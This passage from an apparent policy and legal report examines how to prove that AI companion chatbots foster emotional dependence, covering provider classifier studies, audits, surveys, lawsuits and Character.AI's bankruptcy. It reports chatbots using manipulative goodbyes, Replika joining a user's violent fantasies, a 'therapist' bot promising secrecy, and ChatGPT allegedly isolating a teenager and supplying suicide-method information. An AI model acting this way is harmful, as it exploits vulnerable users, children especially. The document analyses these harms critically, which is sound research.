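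Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use an AI companion, with their parents' consent, and randomly give half of them a version without the pleading and the hints. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and the trial could measure sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut back. The trial would also need the provider's cooperation or an order from a regulator, and support for any teenager upset by the change.

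## Observation of deployed systems: conversation records, audits and surveys

Conversation records and surveys can cover people whom trials mostly leave out, such as children, people in crisis, and people who have confided in the same chatbot for a year. But without random assignment, they can't establish that the chatbot caused a user's problems.

### How software looks for dependence

A large provider holds millions of conversations, too many and too private for its staff to read. Researchers therefore use classifiers, which in these studies are language models instructed to answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as whether the user seems lonely. The researchers then analyse the answers without reading the conversations.

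For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Five of them covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. When one of these five flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked for related details, such as whether the user was seeking support or ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey".

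The researchers compared a random sample of people who talked to ChatGPT aloud with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Still, most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, including a few people who triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

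A regulator who asks a provider for average rates will therefore learn little. Asking how the rates vary between users would be more useful, since a small group with very high rates may be the vulnerable group that EU consumer law allows authorities to consider separately.

The researchers also followed heavy users for about three months. Emotional content stayed level or declined for most of them but rose steadily for a small group. Developing dependence would produce this pattern in the records, but the researchers said they could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the increase.

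Some evidence suggests that the classifiers detect something real, because people who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. However, only about 400 people answered the survey and had enough conversations in English to compare. The results also don't carry over to people who type, since most of the classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

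### From 0.15% to more than a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company's criteria distinguish healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. These criteria are close to the strict definition of emotional dependence, but they don't require that the person has trouble cutting back.

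By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rate still applied, about 1.35 million people showed these signs each week. The European Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant, so a provider can't dismiss the problem just because the percentage is small.

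But the number is uncertain. OpenAI compares its method to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million users are dependent. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 dependent users and 999 others. The company would report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.1%, and more than half of the people it had flagged would not be dependent.

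The estimate could also be too low. Someone who stays up until 4 a.m. every night discussing films with ChatGPT may never write anything that suggests dependence. Different people may also show signs in different weeks, so the total over a year could be much higher than the total in any one week.

The announcement also contains evidence about precautions. OpenAI trained the model to encourage contact with other people, and it estimates that replies that failed its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in recent use. On deliberately difficult conversations, the new model met the standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o on another set of difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies.

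These results make it hard for a large provider to argue that it cannot change such behaviour. They do not show that users benefited, because OpenAI published figures on ChatGPT's replies but not on whether people became less attached.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, worked with outside researchers to study 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several four-point scales (none, mild, moderate or severe).

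The study was mainly about "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the AI. The researchers rated reliance and attachment separately, as conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. On the reliance scale, someone with mild reliance checks the assistant habitually but functions normally without it. Someone with moderate reliance has difficulty functioning and is distressed when the assistant is unavailable, and someone with severe reliance can't get through the day without it.

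The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about 0.26% of the whole sample. Some of these users worried about message limits, and some kept coming back after saying they intended to act independently. In roughly a quarter of the conversations, the user had no other sources of support, was estranged from them or had rejected them. These details are more useful to a regulator than the overall rate, because returning against one's stated intention is evidence of distorted behaviour.

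The rates from the two companies measure different things:

| What the company measured | Rate | What it would mean at large scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% per week | 1.35 million of 900 million weekly users |
| Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance | About 0.26% | 260,000 of 100 million daily conversations |
| Claude conversations with severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 300,000 of 100 million daily conversations |
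| Claude conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 of 100 million daily conversations |

The 100 million is the researchers' assumption about a large chatbot, not a count of Claude's conversations. Claude's rates also can't be converted into numbers of people, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. One person with 20 worrying conversations would count 20 times, and someone whose dependence showed only across several conversations might be missed.

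More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is accurate enough for a broad picture, but an error of one level can matter a lot in law. On the attachment scale, "mild" covers pleasant routines and "moderate" covers substituting the AI for human relationships, so such an error could make a fond user appear dependent.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which adds to the concern about training on users' approval. But in a test on 360 difficult prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies overall. The risk may therefore depend a good deal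 on whether a provider trains directly on users' ratings.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise continued over several months instead of appearing all at once. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A regulator who sees a similar rise after a product update should check whether the users changed too.

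### Tests with invented users

Researchers without access to a company's records can still talk to its chatbot. To hold many conversations, they use one language model to play a vulnerable user and another to judge the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky decision, to produce 30 simulated users. Each held several conversations with each of nine chatbots, and automated judges scored how the risk changed from one reply to the next.

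*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) based its simulated users on reported cases. One concerned a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who believed Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. He fell while travelling to meet her and later died. The researchers used such cases to generate 8,640 conversations with four models. In *SimAI* (2026), simulated users exposed failures similar to those psychologists had found by playing patients, including excessive agreement with harmful reasoning.

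These tests can support findings about a chatbot's conduct. If the same simulated user gets a safe reply from one chatbot and a clingy one from another, the difference comes from the chatbots. But no simulated user becomes dependent, and the profiles in *A clinically validated framework* are approximations that nobody has calibrated to real patients.

### Six weeks with Replika, Character.AI and My AI

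SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three products by hand over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. The testers played invented people in unscripted sessions of about 30 minutes. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya" was in a violent relationship and consulted a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, talked to My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

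Replika moved towards romance without an explicit request, even in its "friend" mode, and proposed imaginary dates. At first it discouraged Mark's violent fantasies, but over time it joined in and made suggestions. It stayed more cautious about self-harm, where any sign of suicidal thoughts triggered a special procedure and helpline numbers.

The therapist chatbot on Character.AI promised Maya that it would keep their conversations secret and presented itself as an adequate source of support. When she had been inactive for a while, Character.AI emailed her to invite her back. Snapchat's My AI repeatedly refused to flirt with Anna and referred her to trusted adults, but Snapchat pins the chatbot to the top of a user's friends list.

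The test found features that developers had built and behaviour that they may not have planned. Replika gives daily rewards for returning and points for every message, with more points for longer ones, and it advertised its paid version when conversations became intimate. A developer must have built the points system, but the imaginary dates could have come from written instructions or from training, and the transcripts don't show which.

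Each invented person used only one app, so the test is also a weak basis for ranking the three apps. My AI may have refused to flirt because it is a safer product or because Anna was a minor. The testers warn that chatbots change quickly and give different answers to the same message, and that invented users may make the effects look larger or smaller than they are.

### What a short audit misses

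A one-off audit can reveal behaviour that appears early. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative goodbyes after only four exchanges, so their audit's brevity did not weaken that finding. But a short audit that finds nothing is poor evidence that the product is safe.

Suppose an assistant acts hurt when a user says goodnight, but only if the user has returned on 20 evenings and mentioned living alone. An auditor could hold 1,000 separate conversations from new accounts without seeing this, because the assistant would have no earlier conversations or routine to respond to. The audit would therefore miss the replies that the users at greatest risk receive.

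*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to vulnerable users. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and became more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere. In the six-week test, Replika became less cautious about violence. Repeated use can therefore make a chatbot safer or less safe, and which of these will happen can't be predicted from a test on the first day. The study also found signs that each product's responses varied with users' existing psychological risks and their bond with the companion.

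Companies recognise the problem. OpenAI listed safeguards in long conversations as an area it needed to improve, and has since described risk that "only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term challenge.

In longer audits, the provider may update its model partway through, and the update could also explain a change in how the chatbot acts. To check for this, an auditor could open a new account at the end and send the same messages from the old and new accounts on the same day. If the chatbot repeatedly acted hurt only on the old account, the conversation history would be the likely explanation. If it did so on both, an update would be more likely.

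### Children who use companions

Surveys can reach people whose conversations researchers never see. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov questioned 970 French children aged 11 to 17, and 1,138 parents, for interface, a technology policy institute. Galissaire reports that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

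The survey also found that 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most of these services do not allow children under 13. This could help a regulator argue that a provider had reason to know it had child users. The sign-up test by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC could support the same argument. Character.AI and My AI both rejected an under-age date of birth, then accepted the same email address with an older one, although Character.AI sometimes required an extra step, while Replika blocked the address.

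Evidence of dependence is weaker. Among companion users, 59% said they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 45% of general assistant users. But 92% of all the teenagers who used generative AI said this about at least one tool, so the question can't be used to tell a dependent child from an ordinary one. Galissaire warns against treating the answers as evidence of addiction.

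Half of regular AI companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. This may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out an AI companion. A provider could fairly argue this in its defence, but it would also be admitting that its product attracts unhappy children, which makes harm easier to foresee.

The wording of a survey can also inflate its results. A 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. If one pupil tells 25 classmates about an AI boyfriend, all 26 can truthfully answer yes. The poll shows that teenagers have heard of such relationships, but a regulator shouldn't use it to estimate how many teenagers have had one.

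### People who never went looking for a companion

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, using a language model to classify its 1,506 top-ranked posts. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally while the person was using AI for something practical, while 6.5% described deliberately looking for a companion. ChatGPT appeared as the partner in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

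The first two figures amount to about 154 and 98 posts, and the large majority fit neither category. The study therefore shows that many AI relationships begin by accident, but not that most do. Replika users may post in Replika's own community instead.

It matters that these relationships began by accident, because the American unfairness test covers only injuries that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet did not choose a relationship with a chatbot, as someone who downloads an app advertised as a girlfriend does. The spreadsheet user would also never have seen a warning that appears only in companion apps.

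In the same posts, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency and 4.3% described avoiding relationships with people, while 25.4% reported a clear overall benefit and 3.0% reported overall harm. These percentages are weak evidence of either benefit or harm, because members of a supportive community chose which posts to vote up, and people who had given up their companion after a bad experience had little reason to stay. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second language model, the two models agreed only moderately.

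Researchers also have to check whom a post is about. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment. Counting every mention of addiction in such communities would therefore include arguments about other people.

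### What the provider could have known

Observation is most useful for proving foreseeability. Since April 2025, any provider has been able to read that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of heavy users, and since October 2025, that the largest chatbot has users who may be attached to it at the expense of the rest of their lives. The instructions for the classifiers used in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and *Who's in Charge?* are also public. Another company would have to pay to run the classifiers and check that they worked on its own product, but it wouldn't have to invent a method, so the unaware provider in version A would struggle to explain why it never tried them.

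A provider can hold conversation records without knowing what is in them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A provider that has flagged a problem but has too few staff to read the results has moved some way from version A towards version B, in which it knows and does nothing.

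A company may know that many of its users are dependent without knowing whether its assistant made them so. It could find out with an A/B test, comparing how often users of each version show signs of attachment. This would be close to a trial, but with far more people and under ordinary conditions. Outsiders can't run such a test, and companies choose whether to publish the results.

AI companies also choose which other figures to release. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment includes no separate figure for minors and no information on how long people remain attached. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI document classed 15% of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice, almost half of them about relationships. According to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026), an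 employee had passed the document to the New York Times, and OpenAI had not published the figure. Faisal adds that OpenAI staff had warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame users' emotions.

Published research is still better than none, and a regulator that treated every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing would discourage companies from looking. But some of the evidence may be deleted before anyone asks for it. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so its researchers had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. Deleting private conversations protects users, but it can also erase the record of the months in which someone became dependent.

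## Company records, case reports and lawsuits

A lawsuit can preserve evidence that a company would otherwise delete. American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it foresees a lawsuit, and the other side can demand internal messages, test results and monitoring data. Lawsuits also describe what happened to one person, often in painful detail.

### What one person's story can prove

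The complaint in Garcia v. Character Technologies describes one person closely, much as a medical case report does. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had fallen in love with a chatbot modelled on a character from Game of Thrones, become withdrawn, quit his school basketball team, and looked for other devices when his parents took his phone away. If this is accurate, he met the strict definition of emotional dependence, because he couldn't cut back and the chatbot had displaced other parts of his life.

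A case like this is good evidence that a harm can happen and of how it unfolded. The order of events matters most. According to the complaint, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Setzer's severe decline began soon after he started using the app in April 2023. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing symptoms also check whether the symptoms fade when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient starts again. A parent who takes away a child's phone for two weeks is doing a rough version of that test.

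One case can't show how often the harm happens. Lawyers pick the most serious cases and quote the most damaging messages. Even a long list of deaths is hard to interpret, because about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before.

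A court can rule on one family's claim without knowing the rate, but it has to decide whether this person would have come to harm anyway. A transcript is only partial evidence on that question, because it can show that a chatbot encouraged a boy to stay but not what he would have done that month without the chatbot.

### Is a companion app a product?

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling made no finding about what the chatbot did to Setzer.

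Its most important part concerned product liability. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, so a provider like the one in version A could be liable even though it never knew about the harmful pattern. But courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included missing age checks and reporting tools. The EU has settled the question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, includes software and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases.

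The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Conway's distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strong in cases of unplanned dependence. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but an assistant that sounds hurt when a user says "goodnight" does so entirely in words, which its provider would call expression. A plaintiff could instead argue that the training was defective, for example because the provider tuned a model on return visits without testing what it had learned. That argument seems compatible with the ruling, though Conway did not have to decide it.

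Conway allowed the negligence claim because releasing the app "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the defendants could control. She also allowed a claim that they had failed to warn parents. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which required the worst state of mind of any of the claims, partly because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. The claims based on a defect or a foreseeable risk survived.

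The case never reached a jury. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the January 2026 settlement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The agreement was only "in principle" at that point, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. The final dismissal came in October, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

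Garcia is a useful precedent on which claims a court will hear, but because the case settled, it does not establish that a chatbot caused a death or made anyone dependent. A settlement is not an admission, and companies sometimes settle defensible cases to avoid a jury that may sympathize with the plaintiff.

### The cases against OpenAI

Raine v. OpenAI is closer to unplanned dependence, because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They alleged that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. They later amended the complaint to allege that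 OpenAI had weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, arguing that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required parental consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm. The parents' complaint and OpenAI's answer are both pleadings, so neither is proof. The parents concentrate on what the chatbot did, while the company concentrates on what caused the death.

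Many similar claims have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. The campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims echo those the states had just settled with Meta. Because the complaints share so much text, they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

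### What the social media juries decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had become hooked on their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports the verdict, which came a day after another jury found against Meta in New Mexico.

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its service, whether it had failed to warn of the danger, and whether this was a substantial factor in the woman's harm. They answered yes and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. To answer yes, they did not have to find that the companies wanted anyone to become addicted.

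The jurors then found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. In California, malice includes a conscious disregard of other people's safety, and the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The punitive half of the $6 million total therefore depended on something much closer to knowledge than the carelessness that supported the other half.

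New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for misleading the public about safety and exploiting children's inexperience. This case is a weaker comparison because much of it concerned sexual predators on Meta's platforms rather than compulsive use.

Neither verdict settles the law. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the first one, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes Meta's appeal in July. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Through this settlement and Meta's $17 billion settlement with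 the states, companies are paying large sums under a legal theory that appeal courts have hardly examined.

### How a record changes what a company knew

Internal documents were central to the Los Angeles case. The plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set goals for increasing the time people spent on its apps. Zuckerberg answered that the company had since abandoned such goals. The lawyers also used a message in which an employee called Instagram a drug, and Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. In the survey, teenagers who had been through more adverse events reported less control over their social media use, and parental supervision made little difference. Meta objected that the study had measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not addiction.

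These records prove different things. Applied to the running example, in which an assistant learns to tell lonely users that it missed them, they would work roughly as follows:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A target for return visits | The company wanted people to come back more often | Whether it knew why they did |
| An automatic flag on a conversation | The company's software detected a sign of trouble | Whether any person saw it |
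| A warning from an employee | Someone at the company saw the danger | Whether the warning was specific and reached anyone who could act |
| A study of lonely users | The company knew who was affected and how | Whether the study was sound |
| A launch decision that mentions the study | The company accepted the risk | Whether it expected serious harm |

A rising return rate on a dashboard does not take a provider out of version A, because people also come back to useful products. The figure is more damaging if someone has broken it down by type of user. If a chart showed that the whole increase came from people who mention being alone, the provider would be in version B, in which it knows about the pattern and does nothing. If a manager then wrote that the goodbyes should stay because retention was up, the provider would be in version C.

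Warnings from staff are easy to overrate. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, someone will have compared the product to a drug, and a joke in a chat is poor evidence of what the company had established. In Garcia, the plaintiff relied on concerns Google employees had raised by 2021 that users of a forerunner of Character.AI might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway held that this could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" of a defective product. Goldman replies that Google or Character.AI may have dealt with the concern afterwards, which the court could not consider at that stage. The employees were also warning about people reading intentions into text, which is a different concern from children being unable to stop using the product.

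A test result that managers set aside is stronger evidence than the vague doubts of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o update, because it is specific and someone had to decide what to do about it. School districts suing Meta in a separate federal case cite a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts allege that Meta ended the research and buried the result. Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. That explanation is much more believable if Meta recorded the flaw at the time than if lawyers found it five years later.

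Automatic records are the hardest to classify. If the Raines are right about the 377 flags, OpenAI's systems recorded the information, but perhaps no employee saw it. A court could reasonably find that a company that builds a detector and never reads its output has chosen not to know. That argument would apply to many providers, since detection at this scale has to be automatic.

Outsiders can also create a record. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* mentions a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded that Character.AI's maker and other AI companies adopt safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company that received the letter can't say nobody had raised the problem, though it can still say it didn't know about a particular phrase.

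A study from March can't prove that a company knew of a problem when it released a model in January, though it can prove that keeping the model available in April was a choice. American evidence rules generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, but plaintiffs can use it to show that the improvement was possible if the company denies that.

### Four defences

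Companies argue that people choose to use the product and can stop. This argument has not worked well so far in cases about children. In Garcia, the court accepted for the time being that the mother would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, so a choice made without a warning did not defeat the claim. The argument should be stronger against adults, and in many states a jury can also reduce an adult's damages in proportion to the adult's own fault.

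**Other causes.** Meta told the Los Angeles jury that the plaintiff's troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that its records showed she used the service too little to be addicted. The jury found against both companies, because a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause. The verdict depended heavily on that legal test and on one woman's evidence, so it doesn't establish that social media generally causes such harm. OpenAI raises the same defence in its answer in Raine, and it may be the most promising one for chatbot companies because loneliness and depression often come before heavy use.

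**Free speech.** Courthouse News reports that Character.AI compared Garcia's case to failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* explains, in its account of the motion to dismiss, that the company had plenty of precedent. Goldman is baffled that Conway declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, since in his view stringing words together is speech. He expected the issue to return later in the case. He also cites Angelilli v. Activision, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its users. The court reasoned that "addictive" was largely another word for engaging, and that expression does not lose protection because it is effective. The settlement in Garcia ruled out an appeal, so the two decisions still conflict.

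**Platform immunity.** Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Los Angeles judge dealt with it by telling jurors to disregard the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen and to consider only how the companies designed and ran their services. Goldman also considers this distinction between content and design nonsensical.

Section 230 is of little help to chatbot companies, because their own models, rather than users, write the replies. Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, though it might have a better argument where a user had created a possessive character for others to talk to. The free-speech defence is likely to matter more for chatbots than it has for social media feeds. A plaintiff can challenge endless scrolling without mentioning any post, but would have to quote a chatbot message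 that expresses hurt when a user says goodbye in order to challenge it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Plaintiffs who win may collect little if the company has no money. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Computing costs were also part of the trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court papers showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

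*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the results of the 1 December auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. The court will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret.

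In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, people with claims over past harm would normally be unable to pursue the new owner and would have to seek a share of the sale money alongside other creditors. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* puts the company's debts at between $50 million and $100 million, so the money may not cover every claim. This makes it more important for claimants to have a solvent co-defendant. Conway had let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology was allegedly built into the app. Goldman fears that this theory could expose any company that supplies models to liability.

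Orders to change the chatbot are also at risk. Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction against Character.AI, as well as penalties and the company's profits. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but an injunction against a company that no longer runs the app would achieve nothing unless it also bound the buyer. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia therefore told the court that the platform can't be transferred without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. Regardless, the new owner would be responsible for what the chatbot does after the transfer.

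Jones discusses a more drastic remedy, destroying the models. The FTC has required this before. In 2022, for example, the former Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children under 13. Those orders concerned unlawfully obtained data, not dependence. Still, deleting a model would remove a learned habit more surely than a fine would, but it would also remove companions that many users value.

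The sale also affects the evidence. Hong reports that the company's data cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. Those scores could help show what the company knew and when. After the states objected, Character.AI announced that the minors' accounts and data would not go to Smirks and Pangs. The best evidence of what happened to the children could be lost unless someone preserves those records securely.

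### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against the companion app Replika without having to prove any of this. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The Garante's 2023 order on Replika mentioned risks to children and emotionally fragile users from a chatbot that intervenes in their moods. But it fined Luka for more ordinary violations. Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing personal data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no working age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante did not find that Replika had made anyone dependent, and it did not need to find that Luka had intended or known about such an effect.

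The evidence was correspondingly simple. An official can read a privacy notice, or sign up with a child's date of birth, in an afternoon. EU data protection law also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so gaps in Luka's records counted against it. The American advocacy groups that complained to the FTC about Replika alleged that its design made users dependent, which is much harder to prove.

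The drawback is that such a case changes only the conduct the law covers. When the SciencesPo clinic and BEUC tested Replika the winter after the fine, it blocked an under-age sign-up but still became romantic without an explicit request.

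## What a regulator would have to prove, and with what evidence

Few pieces of evidence prove more than one element of a case, so a regulator has to combine several kinds, which different people hold:

| Element | Evidence that can establish it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Transcripts and test conversations; versions of the model from before and after training, to show where the behaviour came from | Users and outside testers; the provider for the older versions |
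| Distortion | A randomised comparison of the assistant with and without the behaviour | Researchers; the provider, from its A/B tests |
| Harm | Medical records, data on sleep and spending, accounts of failed attempts to stop | Users, their families and doctors |
| Causation | For a population, a long randomised trial; for one person, the order of events and what happened when use stopped | The provider could run the trial; families know the history |
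| Foreseeability | Published research, complaints, internal test results, launch decisions | Partly public; the rest with the provider |

Not every law requires all five. New York's list of unsafe features requires little more than the first, while EU consumer law normally requires nothing beyond distortion. The AI Act's bans require the first four, and the European Commission's guidelines add foreseeability when they discuss precautions.

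A regulator could prove technique and distortion fairly easily. The first experiment on manipulative goodbyes needed about 1,200 people and less than half an hour of each person's time. Proving harm and causation would take much larger and longer studies, because serious harm is rare and can take months to develop.

### "Likely", "reasonably likely" and "more likely than not"

"Likely" and "reasonably likely" describe the risk a rule covers. The standard of proof is separate and sets how sure the decision-maker must be that the regulator's factual claims are true.

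The AI Act's bans can apply when harm is only "reasonably likely", but the Act does not say how sure the regulator must be. National courts will apply their own standards, some of which are demanding. German courts, for example, generally must be sure enough to set reasonable doubt aside, even if they cannot rule it out completely. The EU's courts, which would review the AI Office's decisions, give companies the benefit of the doubt when reviewing competition fines and would probably do the same here.

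The test under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. According to the preamble, authorities must use their own judgment, as the test is not statistical. An authority could therefore read an AI's pleading goodbye and conclude, without an experiment, that it would put pressure on a reasonably careful person. Experimental evidence would still help if the company appealed.

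American civil cases mostly use the balance of probabilities, which requires a fact to be more likely than not. Under that standard, the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. An injured person who sues faces the same standard but has to show that the product injured them in particular, so data that is enough for the FTC can be insufficient for the claimant.

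### A rise from 2% to 3%

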